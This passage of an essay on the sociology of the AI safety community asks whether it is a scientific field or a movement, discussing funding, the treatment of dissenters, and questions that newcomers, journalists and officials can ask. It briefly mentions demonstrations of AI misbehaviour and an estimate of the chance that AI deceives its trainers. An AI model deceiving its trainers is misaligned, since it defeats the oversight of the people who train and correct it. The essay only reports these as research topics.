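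Much of what a donor would fund for a field is compatible with what a donor would fund for a movement. The two donors disagree about a study that may find the danger smaller than expected. The study is worthwhile for a field, but a campaign may have to explain it to legislators. They also disagree about striking demonstrations of AI misbehaviour, which can persuade an official in five minutes but may need months of checking. Membership standards differ too, because a movement can reasonably reject an organiser who does not believe in its goal, but a research programme that required such belief would lose its best critics.

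Open Philanthropy has at least tried to reward disagreement, offering prizes in 2023 for essays that might change its views on AI risk. One of the two top prizes went to economists who argued that interest rates showed investors did not expect transformative AI soon. Another winner put the chance that AI would deceive its trainers by default below 1 per cent. The six prizes totalled $225,000, an encouraging sum but not enough to support a career.

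One donor can fund both research and campaigning, but researchers with no part in the campaign should choose which research to fund, and every paper should name its funders. Otherwise, sound results will look like propaganda to anyone who checks who paid for them.

### Who belongs and who may disagree

Members of an academic field don't have to agree about its most important claims. A climate scientist who thinks warming will be mild is still a climate scientist if her work is competent. A movement can ask its members to agree, since it exists to get something done. It is unclear whether the AI safety community expects agreement. MATS gave applicants credit for ranking AI risks in a particular order, yet Ahmed told Hendrix that she often met people who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community."

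Some dissenters have done well. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long post on LessWrong arguing against donating to MIRI. It became one of the site's most highly rated posts. He later came to share much of MIRI's concern, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money. But Karnofsky had influence over donors, so people had good reason to be polite to him.

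Alex Turner is a better test because he works in the field and attacked one of its central arguments. He had proved mathematical results about when ideal decision-makers tend to seek power, and people cited them as evidence that AI would be dangerous. In March 2024 he argued on LessWrong that many arguments for existential risk from AI were wrong, and said he sometimes fantasised about retracting his own paper because it might mislead people. He kept working on alignment at Google DeepMind.

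Others have left on worse terms. Torres spent ten years in what they now call the TESCREAL movement, and much of their work was on AI safety. They have since become one of the movement's harshest critics and have received death threats. Brennan condemns the threats but points out that one person in ten thousand is enough to produce them, so they are poor evidence of how most members treat a critic. Whether former colleagues still read and answer Torres's arguments would be better evidence.

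In April 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI, a research group that safety donors had supported, to found Mechanize, a company meant to automate human work. Some members of the community saw this as a betrayal. Scientists often start companies, so the founders had broken no academic rule, but many supporters of a movement would expect more loyalty from people who had used its money.

These are all prominent people, and their cases don't show what happens to a junior researcher whose friends, housing and next grant all come from the community. People who stop believing in the danger and quietly take another job leave no record, and nobody has counted them. One critic who stayed, the organiser of an AI safety programme, complained in a comment on a Transformer article that the community behaves like a start-up and does too little to check its assumptions. Another commenter thought the article's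 criticisms were a few years out of date.

Members' duties to one another also depend on whether the community is described as a field or a movement. Colleagues in a field owe each other honest results, credit, criticism and disclosure of funding. Allies in a movement also expect some public unity and willingness to do dull work for the cause. These duties conflict when a researcher finds a mistake in a claim her allies are about to present to Congress. Staying quiet until after the vote would be loyal to the campaign, but she would give up her claim to be believed as a scientist.

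### What to ask

A newcomer should ask what would happen if she stopped sharing the community's beliefs. She can ask a prospective mentor to name someone who stopped sharing them and still works in the area. She should also keep friends outside the community and, if possible, have a qualification that other employers recognise, so that changing her mind would not leave her without friends or work.

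A journalist can usefully ask how many times a team ran its test, who outside the team has repeated it, and who paid for it. If a source speaks of extinction, she should ask whether the word includes humans being replaced by machines. The same questions apply to critics. Chen, Oduro and both editors of the special issue that published Gebru and Torres have ties to one New York institute, Data & Society, but that does not make them wrong either.

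An official usually has to act before the evidence is complete. She should find out which claim a proposed policy rests on, and whether anyone who wanted to refute it has tried. She should then ask how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real threat, because elected governments have a better right than researchers to decide which mistake to risk. Before relying on an adviser, she can ask what finding would make him withdraw his advice, a question Haas expected an expert to be able to answer.
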